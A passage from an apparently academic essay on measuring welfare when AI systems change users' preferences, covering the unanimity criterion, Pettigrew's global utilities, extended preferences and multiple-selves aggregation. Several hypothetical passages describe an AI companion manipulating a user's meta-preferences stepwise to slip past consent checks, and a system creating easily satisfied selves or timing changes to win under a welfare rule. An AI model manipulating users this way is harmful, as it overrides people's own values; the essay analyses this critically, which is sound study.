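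We could take away influenced Bob's veto, but only after deciding that his preferences are illegitimate, and Carroll and colleagues proposed their rule partly to avoid such decisions. Adding a wiser Bob whom no system could produce wouldn't help. He would add another veto without removing any existing ones, so no additional policy would become unambiguously desirable.

### Leaving people as they are

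Carroll and colleagues don't want to rule out all influence, since some AI systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence people. Unanimity permits some of this influence. If a shy man wants to become more outgoing and would be glad of the change afterwards, both sets of preferences approve. But if he is content to be shy, a therapy chatbot must not try to make him more outgoing, even if he would be glad of it afterwards.

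A defender of this requirement can compare it to medical consent. A doctor normally needs a patient's agreement before operating, even if she is sure the patient will be grateful, and we accept that some people will miss out on helpful treatment as a result. There is also a case for caution when a company can't reliably tell good influence from manipulation and its system talks to millions of people. If the system mistakenly holds back, those people end up roughly where they would have been anyway.

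I think this is a good defence of a restriction on AI systems, but it doesn't show that the people they leave alone are as well off as they could be. Diana's trainer may be right not to nudge her against her wishes, but she may still have a worse life on the couch. An economist can't infer how well off she is from what the trainer was allowed to do. Carroll and colleagues see a trade-off between acting only where the benefit is unambiguous, which risks favouring inaction, and making difficult judgments about acceptable influence, which risks getting them wrong.

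### Pettigrew's before-and-after test

The complaint so far has been that unanimity permits too little, but Pettigrew argues that it can also permit too much. The "as judged by themselves" test depends only on whether the person would welcome a nudge afterwards. A natural repair is to call the nudge legitimate only if the person would welcome it both beforehand and afterwards. The man in Happy Parent would object beforehand, so nudging him to adopt fails the new test. The test depends on what he would say if asked, so nobody has to warn him about the nudge, and a warning might stop it working.

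Carroll and colleagues say that unambiguous desirability generalises Pettigrew's approach to cover systems that act over many steps. But Pettigrew rejects the simple before-and-after test because of a case he calls Unhappy Parent. He notes in a shorter account that Bykvist also has a version of this case.

| When he is asked | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
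| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

This man slightly prefers being a parent before he decides, and he still prefers it after adopting, so both sets of preferences approve a nudge to adopt. But if he adopted, he would value his life far less than he expected to, and far less than he would have if he had stayed child-free. Pettigrew thinks the man would do better to stay child-free, with a slight regret, than to live a life he values at only 12.

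Charlie's case has the same structure. Calm Charlie and anxious Charlie both want to drink more water. The anxiety lowers anxious Charlie's reward by the same amount whether he drinks a little or a lot, so it doesn't affect how much he prefers to drink. ParetoUD therefore permits the system to make him anxious. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

A defender of unanimity can ask what the unhappy parent knew. In Pettigrew's theory, outcomes are whole histories, which include how much the person values his life at each time. The test assumes full information, so the nudge fails it if learning about his later unhappiness would have changed the man's mind. If he knew and still preferred to adopt, the nudge agrees with what he wants at every stage. Carroll and colleagues would similarly respect a person's autonomy when a system could raise her ratings only by acting against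 all of her reward functions.

This reply gives a reason to let the man adopt. It is a weaker reason for a government to push him to adopt, and it doesn't establish that adopting makes him better off. The defender could instead say that the fall from 128 to 12 is meaningless, because only the order within each row counts. That would be consistent with the rest of the unanimity criterion, but it ignores what makes the case troubling.

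Pettigrew's replacement still asks whether the person would welcome the nudge both before and after. Each time, however, it uses what he calls global utilities, which are weighted averages of how the person values a life at different times. Suppose the man gives his present self three-quarters of the weight and his future self one-quarter. Before adopting, his global utility for parenthood is

(3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99.

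His global utility for staying child-free is 120, so the nudge fails. In Happy Parent, the same weights give a global utility of 38 for parenthood and 12 for staying child-free. That nudge now passes, provided the man still gives more weight to his present self after adopting. Pettigrew had used this nudge as an example of a seemingly illegitimate one.

The verdicts depend on the weights. With 95% of the weight on the present self, the unhappy parent's global utility for parenthood is about 122, and the nudge passes. With 97%, the happy parent's is 11.6, and the nudge fails. Pettigrew accepts that people's weights are hard to discover and that many people have never settled on any. In that case, he would require strong evidence that the person would choose weights favouring the nudge both before and after it. Without that requirement, a government could shape what its citizens want, which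 he compares to party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same worry may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life, and a company whose AI companion talks to someone every evening could have that kind of power.

Even with agreed weights, Pettigrew's new test can reject the nudge only if the unhappy parent's 12 after adopting and his 120 before it are measured in the same units. The unanimity criterion does not require this. If we multiply both of his numbers after adopting by 100, so that 8 and 12 become 800 and 1,200, he still prefers being a parent by the same proportion. But before adopting, his global utility for being a parent rises from 99 to 396, and the nudge passes.

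## Can satisfaction before and after the change be put on one scale?

Pettigrew's revised test needs a common scale for preferences before and after a change. Such a scale would also allow a more direct answer about Ana. We could compare how well off she was when she loved the choir and sang in it with how well off she is now that she loves the feed and watches it. We could then judge her evenings in each period by the preferences she had at the time.

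*Welfare economics of variable tastes* (Harsanyi, 1953) takes up the problem that varying tastes pose for welfare economics. If a person's utilities before and after a change of tastes were comparable, we could say that the change benefits her if her new situation satisfies her new tastes more than her old situation satisfied her old ones. But Ana's two rankings don't make her utilities comparable, since either column can be rescaled without the other. In work on comparing the welfare of different people, Harsanyi also suggested where the missing comparison might come from.

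### Extended preferences

An extended preference ranks pairs made of a situation and the kind of person who lives in it. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of two diners. Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also prefer eating meat as herself, with her tastes, to eating fish as Laurence, with his. A ranking of such pairs compares levels of welfare across people. If the ranking also covers gambles between pairs, it can compare the sizes of gains and losses.

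Ana has four possible evenings and two possible sets of tastes, which makes eight pairs. Her table separately ranks the four pairs with her earlier tastes and the four with her later ones, but it doesn't show how to merge the two lists. There are 70 ways to merge them without ties. Half of them rank singing in the choir and loving it first, and the other half rank watching the feed and loving it first. An extended preference would select one of the 70.

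Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense, since Makena could not possibly be Laurence. Greaves and Lederman reply that people have other attitudes of this kind. The philosopher John Perry described seeing a trail of spilled sugar in a supermarket before realising that he was the one spilling it. The sentence "John Perry is making a mess" could have taught him this only if he knew that he was John Perry. If beliefs can be about oneself in this way, preferences can be too, and people often prefer things they know won't happen. The puzzle hardly arises for Ana anyway, since she can become someone who loves the feed.

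A bigger difficulty is that people may disagree about which pairs are better. Ana might rank the singer who loves singing first before the change, and the viewer who loves the feed first after it. Harsanyi argued that such disagreements would disappear if the description of each life included all the causes of people's tastes, such as genes and upbringing. He reasoned that anyone subject to exactly the same causes would have the same tastes, so if two people seem to rank two lives differently, we can add whatever caused the difference to the description of each life.

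### Broome's objection

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. He distinguishes two kinds of variable in a utility function and separates them with a semicolon, as in U(x; φ). The object variable x describes what a person is comparing, and the causal variable φ explains why she has her tastes. If a change in x raises U, she prefers the new x, but a rise in U caused by a change in φ doesn't show whether she prefers the new φ.

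Suppose someone's taste for comfort, c, over excitement, e, grows with her age, t:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If she has more comfort than excitement, U rises as she gets older. But dividing everything by t/100 gives

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which ranks combinations of comfort and excitement exactly as U does at every age. V falls as she gets older, provided e is greater than 1. She may look forward to old age or dread it, and neither function contains that information.

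Nobody would make this mistake in so simple a case, Broome thinks, but he finds it in a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari. In Broome's simplified version, a person consumes whisky and bread at two times, and the more whisky she drinks at time 1, the more she wants at time 2. Her preferences at time 2 can be represented by either of these functions:

U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂ or U₂′ = w₂ + b₂/w₁,

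where w is whisky, b is bread and the subscripts are times. Suppose she has 2 units of whisky and 6 of bread at time 2.

| Whisky at time 1 | Bread she would trade for a unit of whisky at time 2 | U₂ | U₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1 unit | 8 | 8 |
| 2 units | 2 units | 10 | 5 |

Yaari assumed that one sequence of consumption is better for a person than another if it raises the value of her utility function for at least one time and lowers it for none. But U₂ and U₂′ describe the same person with the same preferences, and the extra whisky at time 1 makes her better off at time 2 according to U₂ and worse off according to U₂′. At time 2 she may not care how much whisky she drank at time 1. Broome adds that Yaari avoided the error in a later paper.

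The unanimity criterion resembles Yaari's condition but avoids the objection, because it holds each set of preferences fixed while comparing outcomes. The objection does apply to real-time reward, which favoured influencing Bob only because it compared influenced Bob's 100 per step with natural Bob's 10. If we divide influenced Bob's numbers by 100, he still wants the theories as consistently as before, but real-time reward now favours leaving natural Bob alone, however long the system runs. Whether Bob has been influenced is a cause of his preferences, but adding up the rewards treats it as something he has ranked.

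Harsanyi's argument goes wrong when it infers a universal preference from a universal function for representing preferences. Broome rejects this inference, though he accepts that tastes have causes, that the same causes would give anyone the same tastes, and that one function, U(x, χ; φ), could therefore describe everybody's extended preferences. Here x now stands for a person's conditions of life and χ for the personal characteristics paired with them. The function contains a different ranking of these pairs for each value of φ. Adding the causes to χ doesn't remove them from φ, because χ describes the characteristics someone is thinking about, while φ describes the ones she actually has.

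Broome uses himself as an example. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he would care less about knowledge as a financial adviser, but he cares about it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Similarly, before the change, Ana can imagine a future in which she loves the feed, but she will still judge that future as someone who loves singing.

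Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If I took on every characteristic of another person, nothing of me would be left, so her life would be exactly as good for me as it is for her. The same is true for anyone else who imagines being her. So there is one answer to which of two lives is better. If people prefer what is better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences.

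Broome accepts this argument up to its last step. My preference for being Makena over being Laurence can hardly make Makena better off than Laurence, so it is hard to defend that step by saying that a life is better for someone because she prefers it. Another possible defense is that rational, well-informed people tend to prefer what is better for them. Broome replies that he and the financial adviser may both be rational and well informed but weigh knowledge and money differently. He doubts that there is always a fact about which of two lives is better. He is sure that we can compare different people's welfare, but thinks the comparisons must rest on something other than preferences.

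His reply to the first defence is less convincing when both people are Ana, because it isn't absurd to think that her own preference between her two possible lives helps determine which is better for her. Greaves and Lederman mention that this could be made precise by treating a person with different preferences at different times as a series of "preference-slices" and comparing the slices. But Ana may have one extended preference before the change and another after it, and Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to expect the two to match.

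### A public standard of welfare

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve says that a government that wants to treat citizens fairly needs a public standard of how well off they are. He thinks this standard should reflect, as far as is reasonable, what each person wants for herself, and should not favour one view of the good life over others. The philosopher Richard Arneson had argued that the best such standard is how well someone's life satisfies the preferences she would have for herself after ideal, well-informed deliberation.

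Voorhoeve tests this proposal on Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker. Business school would replace his artist's preferences with a banker's. We can measure how far a life satisfies Paul's extended preferences by scoring the best possible combination of life and preferences 1 and the worst 0. Another combination gets 0.8 if he is indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best and a 20% chance of the worst.

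| Paul's life | Judged by artist's preferences | Judged by banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist who values art | 0.8 | not given |
| Successful banker who values banking | 0.3 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the preferences that go with it, business school raises Paul's welfare from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores his present wish to remain someone who values art, and it implies that helping him keep that commitment is worth less to him than helping him lose it. If we judge both lives by the artist's preferences, business school lowers his welfare to 0.3, but then we are judging the banker by values he no longer has. Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced Paul or impaired his thinking, so the case doesn't depend on how his preferences formed.

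The step from 0.8 to 1 also depends on how we constructed the scale. The scale treats the best life by an artist's standards as equal to the best life by a banker's. Suppose we scale Ana's two columns this way, assuming that the gaps within each column are meaningful. The choir gets 1 with her earlier tastes and the feed gets 1 with her later ones, so the companion left her as well off as before. Now suppose we had overlooked one possible evening, touring with a professional choir, which would have scored 19 by her earlier preferences and 3 by her later ones. Including it lowers her ordinary choir evenings to 0.5, and the companion now seems to have doubled her welfare. This method gives lower scores to people who can imagine something much better than what they have, so a company could raise its users' scores by making them less ambitious.

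Voorhoeve's objection would still apply even with a better scale. Voorhoeve therefore suggests a different kind of standard, a list of goods that people with very different values can recognise. The list might include health, leisure, family and friends, developing one's abilities, and the conditions that help people keep or develop the tastes they want to have. Critics usually object that such a list doesn't fully respect people's own views of their welfare. Voorhoeve replies that once extended preferences can change, no preference-based standard fully respects those views either.

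A list can't avoid overruling Ana, however. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explains a result by the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu that shows why. Suppose the list has two items, company and ease. The choir scores 2 for company and 1 for ease, and the feed scores 1 and 2. We adopt the rule that a person is better off with more of both, and equally well off with the same scores, whatever her tastes. Then:

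1. A slightly better choir, with a little more of both, is better than the choir.
2. With her later tastes, Ana prefers the feed to the slightly better choir.
3. A slightly better feed is better than the feed.
4. With her earlier tastes, Ana prefers the choir to the slightly better feed.

Together these claims imply that the choir is better than itself. To avoid the contradiction, we must either let the list sometimes override Ana's ranking of her evenings by her tastes at the time, or give up the rule that equal scores mean equal welfare.

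### Sympathetic spectators

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but changes how people form them. Harsanyi asked a spectator to imagine herself in other people's place. Adler objects that she can't always do this, because she couldn't have some of the characteristics that affect another person's welfare without being someone else. He proposes that she rank lives out of sympathy, meaning care and concern for the person living each one. He also drops the assumption that all spectators agree, so comparisons of welfare come from many spectators with different rankings.

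For Ana, the spectators might be friends who want the best for her. They could care about her after the change without liking the feed themselves. This is a natural way to think about someone else's life, but it makes the comparison rest on the friends' rankings. Greaves and Lederman argue that on Adler's account, a spectator who ranks Makena's life above Laurence's is expressing a belief that Makena is better off. If so, the ranking can't explain what makes her better off, as a preference-based theory needs it to. And if Ana's friends disagree, someone has to combine their rankings, which leads to problems related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of rules for combining preferences.

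Greaves and Lederman identify a further difficulty for any version of this approach. A spectator might think that even if Ana loves the feed, she would be better off without it. That contradicts Ana's own later ranking, which puts the feed above boredom. Harsanyi excluded such opinions with his "principle of acceptance", which requires everyone who imagines being Ana to accept her ranking of her own options. Greaves and Lederman point out that ordinary requirements of rationality and full information don't imply this principle. Without it, respecting each person's ranking of her own options can conflict with respecting extended preferences that everyone shares. They conclude that anyone who bases comparisons on extended preferences must overrule people about their own lives, leave a great many comparisons unmade, or accept a strange and unattractive account of how preferences determine welfare.

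### Approximate comparisons

Pivato is willing to leave many comparisons unmade. He describes a person by a psychological state ψ, which includes her tastes, beliefs and memories, and a physical state φ, which includes her health, wealth and surroundings. He assumes an objective but incomplete ranking of the combined states (ψ, φ). For any one psychology, the ranking must match how a person with that psychology ranks physical states. It may leave states with different psychologies unranked, but for any person in any physical state, there must be some physical state that would be at least as good for someone else and another that would be no better.

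He says we should judge therapy or education by directly comparing how well off the person is before it with how well off she will be afterwards, rather than by her preferences at either time. He thinks people already make such comparisons. An adult may remember that she enjoyed the piano less as a teenager than she does now, and someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug is choosing between possible future selves.

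One of Pivato's models assumes that everyone's utilities have the same unit but that the zero points may differ. The difference can be larger for people whose psychologies are further apart. A later state with utility r₂ is better than an earlier one with utility r₁ only if

r₂ > r₁ + c · d^γ,

where d is the psychological distance, and c and γ are constants. So the later number must exceed the earlier one by more than a margin of error. The following table applies the model to Ana with two different margins.

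| Before the change | After the change | Margin of 2 | Margin of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom (1) | Feed (9) | Better | Better |
| Feed (4) | Feed (9) | Better | No verdict |
| Choir (10) | Mixed evenings (6) | Worse | No verdict |
| Choir (10) | Feed (9) | No verdict | No verdict |

This kind of comparison can do more than the unanimity criterion. With a margin of 2, Ana counts as better off if she was already watching the feed and came to love it. The comparison could also explain what is troubling about Pettigrew's unhappy parent, who goes from valuing a child-free life at 120 to valuing parenthood at 12. But the model assumes a common unit, and someone still has to choose the margin. Because the margin grows with psychological distance, the more thoroughly a companion changed Ana, the harder it would be to show that it harmed her.

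Pivato suggests several ways to obtain an incomplete ranking without assuming a unit. One is to ask each member of a jury to rank all the combined states, then accept only the comparisons on which every member agrees. The result depends on who is on the jury. If each of the 70 ways to merge Ana's two lists had one supporter, the jurors would agree only on the order within each list.

Another way is to link together many small comparisons. People may be good at comparing themselves with others whose minds are very similar, including their own recent past selves. Pivato gives an example of how this can fail. Four psychological types are arranged in a circle, and each thinks the next would be better off even with one unit less. Someone could start with 9 units, go round the circle approving every change, and return to her original psychology with 5. He proves that the method works if the small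 comparisons fit together and any loop of types can shrink, link by link, to a single type. Nobody knows whether human minds meet these conditions.

Pivato leaves open whether the objective ranking measures happiness, preference satisfaction or the opportunities a person has. If it measures happiness, we need evidence of how happy Ana was before the change and how happy she is now, which her rankings of the evenings don't contain. If it measures preference satisfaction, we need to know what makes one set of satisfied preferences better than another.

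### Can meta-preferences decide?

One possible answer relies on people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about which preferences to have. A smoker may wish she didn't want cigarettes, and someone bored by jazz may wish he enjoyed it. Voorhoeve argues that meta-preferences are central to most people's lives. Someone committed to ending world poverty also wants to go on caring about it, and a loving partner takes steps to stay in love.

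An extended preference includes meta-preferences, because it ranks lives together with the tastes of the person living them. Voorhoeve imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes equally. One would gladly trade her love of food for a love of music, if she had enough chances to hear it, and the other wouldn't. They rank restaurants identically, so we can't work out their meta-preferences from what they order.

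Some changes of taste are easy to judge because the person's extended preference stays the same. Voorhoeve describes a hedonist who plans a birthday dinner at a fish restaurant, but by her birthday she would rather have steak. She has always ranked lives by how much pleasure they give her, so we can ask whether she would get more pleasure from eating fish when she has a taste for fish or from eating steak when she has a taste for steak. The problem arises only if her extended preference changes too, as Paul's does.

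If the companion changes Ana's view of which tastes are worth having, asking which view she would prefer to hold doesn't solve the problem, because the companion could change that preference too, and the same is true at every further level. Greaves and Lederman argue that preferences over alternatives that already include preferences are not logically circular, so a single ranking could cover all the levels at once. This makes the regress easier to describe but doesn't end it, because Ana could hold one such ranking in January and a different one in June.

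We could stop the regress by deferring to her original meta-preferences. They may well change more slowly than her tastes, which would make them a useful check if someone recorded them before she installed the companion. But they could be as mistaken as her original preferences. For example, a person raised to despise music might wish never to enjoy it.

An AI system could also change the meta-preferences first. In January, Ana loves the choir and wants to go on loving it. Suppose the companion never mentions the feed that month, but persuades her that no taste is better than any other and that it is sensible to want whatever is easiest to get. In February she still loves the choir, but would now welcome coming to love the feed. In March the companion changes her taste, with her full approval. Checking each change of taste against the meta-preferences she held at the time would reveal nothing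 wrong, because her January meta-preferences covered music and entertainment but not the beliefs behind those meta-preferences.

Voorhoeve describes someone who ranks her possible preferences only by how easily she can satisfy them, and argues that such a person couldn't be committed to any cause, relationship or set of values. She would be an ideal customer for a company that sells something cheap to supply. A rule to stop companies from making people like her would have to protect meta-preferences as well as tastes, so it would need some test of how a meta-preference was formed.

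### What Ana's meta-preference would have to contain

A wish to be the sort of person who loves singing wouldn't settle Ana's case, because it ranks tastes without specifying how she would spend her evenings. She might want to love singing if she can sing in the choir, but prefer to love the feed if the choir closes down. Her meta-preference has to compare singing in the choir and loving it with watching the feed and loving it. If she also cares how she came by her tastes, the comparison must include that history. Otherwise we might use her general approval of loving the feed to justify months of persuasion that she would have objected to.

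The comparison must also apply to times when she has her later tastes, so it can't be conditional on her still loving singing. And it must be about what is good for her. She might want to keep singing because the choir would struggle without her. That is a reason for her to stay, but it doesn't show that leaving made her worse off.

Finally, she has to rank the two lives the same way before and after the change. Suppose that in both January and June, Ana would rather be a singer who loves singing than a viewer who loves the feed. In June she still chooses the feed every evening because the choir now bores her, but she wishes it didn't, like the smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she had never started. The companion has made her worse off by a standard she held throughout, even though in June she ranks evenings with the feed first. By the same reasoning, if she had preferred the life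 with the feed at both times, the companion would have made her better off, even though in January she ranked evenings with the choir first.

We would then know whether she gained or lost, but not how much. For us to know how much, her meta-preference would also have to cover gambles, such as a coin toss between singing while loving it and being bored while having her later tastes. Her table of evenings contains none of this information, so someone would have to ask her before the companion changed her and again afterwards. If her answers differed, she would still have two conflicting rankings, but of eight combinations instead of four evenings.

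## Can a person's earlier and later selves be weighed like different people?

Different people also disagree about which outcome is best, and economists have methods for weighing one person's gain against another's loss. If we count Ana before and after the companion's influence as two selves, we could try those methods on her. Unlike the unanimity criterion, a rule that let one self's gain offset the other's loss could rank the choir against the feed.

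### Selves as players in a game

Economists first divided people into selves to explain their behaviour, not to measure their welfare. In 1955 Robert Strotz asked why people plan to save for retirement and then don't. As Carroll and colleagues recount, he showed that people reliably keep to their plans only if they discount the future exponentially, meaning that each extra year of delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion. On this explanation, people who abandon their plans keep the same underlying tastes but give extra weight to whatever is about to happen.

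Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use a standard version of this model. The utility of the self at time t is

u_t = v(c_t) + β · [δ · v(c_{t+1}) + δ² · v(c_{t+2}) + …],

where v(c_t) is the enjoyment she gets from what she consumes at time t, δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. If β is below 1, she may change her mind as a benefit gets closer.

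Suppose Omar has a voucher for a day out that he can use on one of three weekends. His enjoyment of the day would be 4 on the first weekend, 6 on the second and 10 on the third. Let β be 1/2 and δ be 1, and assume that each self is indifferent to the past.

| Omar uses the voucher on | First weekend's self | Second weekend's self | Third weekend's self |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weekend | 4 | 0 | 0 |
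| Second weekend | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Third weekend | 5 | 5 | 10 |

On the first weekend, Omar plans to wait for the third, but if he still has the voucher on the second, he will use it then. Strotz described two ways to deal with this. Omar could bind himself, perhaps by giving the voucher to a friend, or he could consider only plans he will carry out.

In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, whose model of addiction Broome criticised, treated such a person as several players in a game. Each self controls only what happens at its own time, and the economist looks for an equilibrium, where no self would gain by changing only its own plan. Omar's first self can foresee that his second will use the voucher, so waiting is worth only 3 to him and he uses it at once for 4. If he doesn't foresee this, he waits a week and then uses it.

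The equilibrium predicts what a far-sighted Omar will do, but it doesn't show that this is good for him. All three of his selves would have preferred him to use the voucher on the third weekend. To say that he did badly, we need a rule for judging the selves' welfare together.

### Pareto and long-run utility

One such rule is the Pareto criterion. It ranks the third weekend above the first, but it can't rank the third against the second, because the second weekend's self prefers not to wait. The criterion also requires an assumption about how each self feels about the past, a point for which Peitler and Schlag cite 1979 work by the economist Steven Goldman. We can't infer these feelings from people's choices, since nobody can choose what has already happened.

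The other common rule is long-run utility, which Peitler and Schlag attribute to Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999). It leaves out β and adds up enjoyment with only the ordinary discount:

W = v(c₁) + δ · v(c₂) + δ² · v(c₃) + …

Omar's three options score 4, 6 and 10, so he should wait. This amounts to treating his extra impatience as a mistake.

Peitler and Schlag object to both rules. The Pareto criterion leaves many options unranked, and they argue that long-run utility violates the Pareto criterion. Their proof concerns someone whose β is 1, so she always keeps to her plans. Suppose δ is also 1, and she can enjoy 6 today and 4 tomorrow, or 4 today and 6 tomorrow. Today's self is indifferent, since both add up to 10. Tomorrow's self doesn't care about the past and prefers the second option. The second option is therefore better by the Pareto criterion, but long-run utility ranks the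 two equally.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover people like Omar. If β is below 1 and the selves are indifferent to the past, we can rewrite long-run utility as a weighted sum of the selves' own utilities:

W = u₁ + (1 − β)δ · u₂ + (1 − β)²δ² · u₃ + …

For Omar's third weekend, this gives 5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 10, as before. Every self has a positive weight as long as δ is above zero, so the rule never rejects an option that all the selves accept and at least one prefers. The later selves lose their weight only when β reaches 1, so the objection applies only to people without self-control problems, for whom long-run utility isn't intended.

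Peitler and Schlag's broader point, that a person's selves can conflict even when she keeps to her plans, is more persuasive. Economists usually assume they can't, so they judge her welfare by her first self. But she may agree with her earlier self about how much to save from now on and still wish she had saved more before. Her selves would agree completely only if they valued past consumption more than present consumption, and more the longer ago it was. Peitler and Schlag find that implausible.

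Long-run utility can't help with Ana in any case, because her selves disagree about how enjoyable the options would be. It works for Omar because his selves agree about how enjoyable each outing would be and disagree only about how much waiting matters. If we remove the extra impatience, one set of enjoyments remains.

### Rescaling each self from 0 to 1

Peitler and Schlag propose a rule that works even if the selves share no tastes. For each self, they score the worst available option 0, the best 1, and the others in between, then add up each option's scores across the selves. Each self's preferences must be measured on an interval scale, but the rule doesn't require comparing different selves' units beforehand, because it sets every self's distance from worst to best equal to 1.

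They derive the rule by weakening one of the assumptions behind Arrow's impossibility theorem, that the ranking of two options never depends on what else is available. They borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen to show why the ranking might depend on this. Someone may politely leave the last apple in a bowl but take the same apple if there is another one. In their weaker version, removing an option must leave the ranking of the rest unchanged only if every self would be indifferent between that option and some gamble among the rest.

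The equal weights come from impartiality. If each self has an option that is best for that self and worst for all the others, an impartial judge would have no reason to prefer one of these options over another. Since each option gives one self a score of 1 and the others 0, all the selves must have the same weight.

If Ana's two columns are interval scales, the rule favours mixed evenings.

| Ana's evenings | Earlier self | Later self | Sum |
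|---|---|---|---|
| Choir | 1 | 0.250 | 1.250 |
| Mixed evenings | 0.778 | 0.625 | 1.403 |
| AI-generated feed | 0.333 | 1 | 1.333 |
| Boredom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The companion can't change this result by making the later Ana ten times as enthusiastic about everything, because the rescaling would cancel that out. But it could change the result by adding an option. Suppose it offers her a fifth kind of evening, conducting the choir, which is worth 19 by her earlier preferences and 1 by her later ones. Like the professional choir tour in the earlier example, this lowers the earlier self's scores for the original evenings. The combined scores drop to 1.014 for mixed evenings and 1.167 for the feed, while conducting gets 1. The feed now wins, even though only the earlier Ana would have wanted the new option and the rule doesn't choose it.

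Peitler and Schlag have a second rule that avoids this problem. It takes each self's best and worst options from everything possible in the setting, whether or not it is currently available. The companion could then no longer change the result by adding or removing options. Someone would still have to decide what counts as possible, though, and there is no obvious limit to the ways a person could spend an evening.

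Peitler and Schlag apply the first rule to someone who divides a fixed sum of money over her life, again assuming that her selves are indifferent to the past. Under this rule, she should spend more as she gets older. Suppose she has three periods, her enjoyment is the square root of her spending, β is 1/2 and δ is 1. Maximizing long-run utility would divide the money equally, but the first rule would give the three periods about 11%, 29% and 59% of it. The last period gets the most because all three selves value spending in it, while only the first self values spending in the first period.

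They acknowledge that this result depends on indifference to the past, and leave open whether that assumption is plausible. I think the example also shows a problem with counting selves like voters. The last period gets most of the money because more selves have an opinion about it, and it isn't clear why looking forward to something several times should make it so much more important to a person's welfare.

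### Pettigrew's weighted sum

In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew also adds up the selves' utilities but lets their weights differ. He recounts in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he wrote the book after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. He argues that a person making such a decision should think of themselves as a collective of selves with different values. The current self decides on behalf of all of them, much as a state chooses for citizens who disagree. Pettigrew's global utilities, the weighted averages behind the revised test for nudges, come from this theory.

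According to Pettigrew, a person normally has an obligation to give each of his selves some weight, because they are all part of the person he is choosing for. He may give no weight to a self whose values he finds morally abhorrent, as a committed vegetarian might with a past self who valued eating meat. He may owe extra weight to a past self who made a sacrifice for his benefit, or to a future self who will bear most of the consequences of his decision. Pettigrew doesn't give a formula for the weights. Beyond these obligations, the person may choose to give less weight to selves whose values seem alien to him, or to treat all his selves as equally as he can.

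Let w be the weight on Ana's earlier self and 1 − w the weight on her later self. The weighted sums are:

- Choir: 10w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 7w
- Mixed evenings: 8w + 6(1 − w) = 6 + 2w
- Feed: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w
- Boredom: 1

The feed is best if w is below 3/7, mixed evenings are best between 3/7 and 3/5, and the choir is best above 3/5. At equal weights, mixed evenings score 7, while the feed and the choir each score 6.5. Mixed evenings seem a sensible compromise, since neither self ranks them first but both like them fairly well.

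But the compromise depends on the units. Multiplying all the later utilities by ten changes none of her preferences, but at equal weights the feed now scores 47, mixed evenings 34 and the choir 20. To restore the original result, we would have to raise the earlier self's weight from 1/2 to 10/11. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning unless both selves' utilities are measured on a common scale.

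Even with a common scale, the weights are controversial. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher L. A. Paul, who reviewed Pettigrew's book in 2022, didn't find the theory convincing, and that she had earlier argued that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. Someone who takes that view can ask what makes a set of weights the right one. If the answer appeals to Ana's current values, the weights depend on the same standpoint they were supposed to correct.

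Carroll and colleagues think Pettigrew's theory makes significant progress, but they raise two difficulties. One is that reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans if the person reconsiders at every decision. Suppose Ana always gives three-quarters of the weight to her current self. Before the change, the choir scores 8.25 and the feed 5.25, so she plans to keep singing. After the change, the feed scores 7.75 and the choir 4.75, so she gives up the plan, and the weighting has not resolved the disagreement between her earlier and later selves as it was meant to.

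Pettigrew answers a similar worry by returning to the comparison with other people. Someone choosing on behalf of their family should give everyone's interests some weight, but needn't ask what weights each member would have used in their place. This is a reasonable answer for Ana when she has a decision to make, because only her current self can make it. It is less helpful to an economist who wants to know whether the companion benefited her, because he isn't one of Ana's selves and so there is no current self whose weights he should use.

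The other difficulty is that a person's current utilities may already include her concern for her other selves. Natural Bob has presumably considered that he would be happy believing the conspiracy theories, and he still objects. If we add influenced Bob's enthusiasm to natural Bob's objection, we may count the enthusiasm twice. To avoid this, we would need to know how natural Bob felt about the theories apart from any concern for the man he might become, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that we can separate the two.

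### When the decision determines which selves exist

A government deciding whether to build a road can usually weigh the interests of residents who will exist whether or not it builds the road. But the later Ana, who loves the feed, exists only if the companion changes her. An AI system that has to maximize the selves' total satisfaction can therefore increase that total by creating selves who are easy to satisfy.

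Pettigrew's theory takes account of this by evaluating whole histories and including only the selves that exist in each. If the companion leaves Ana alone, she values her life with the choir at 10 throughout. If it changes her, her earlier self values her life with the feed at 4 and her later self values it at 9. The weighted average is 9 − 5w, where w is the earlier self's weight. This is below 10 whatever the weights, so the companion should leave her alone. But if it could make her later self value that life at 90, on a scale that we accept as common to both selves, it should change her unless her earlier self had more than about 93% of the weight.

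Weighing selves by how long they last would give the companion a reason to change Ana early, because doing so could justify the feed. Suppose we judge ten years of her evenings and give each year the same weight. If the companion changes her after seven years, her earlier self has a weight of 0.7 and the choir is best. If it changes her after five, mixed evenings are best, and after four, the feed is best.

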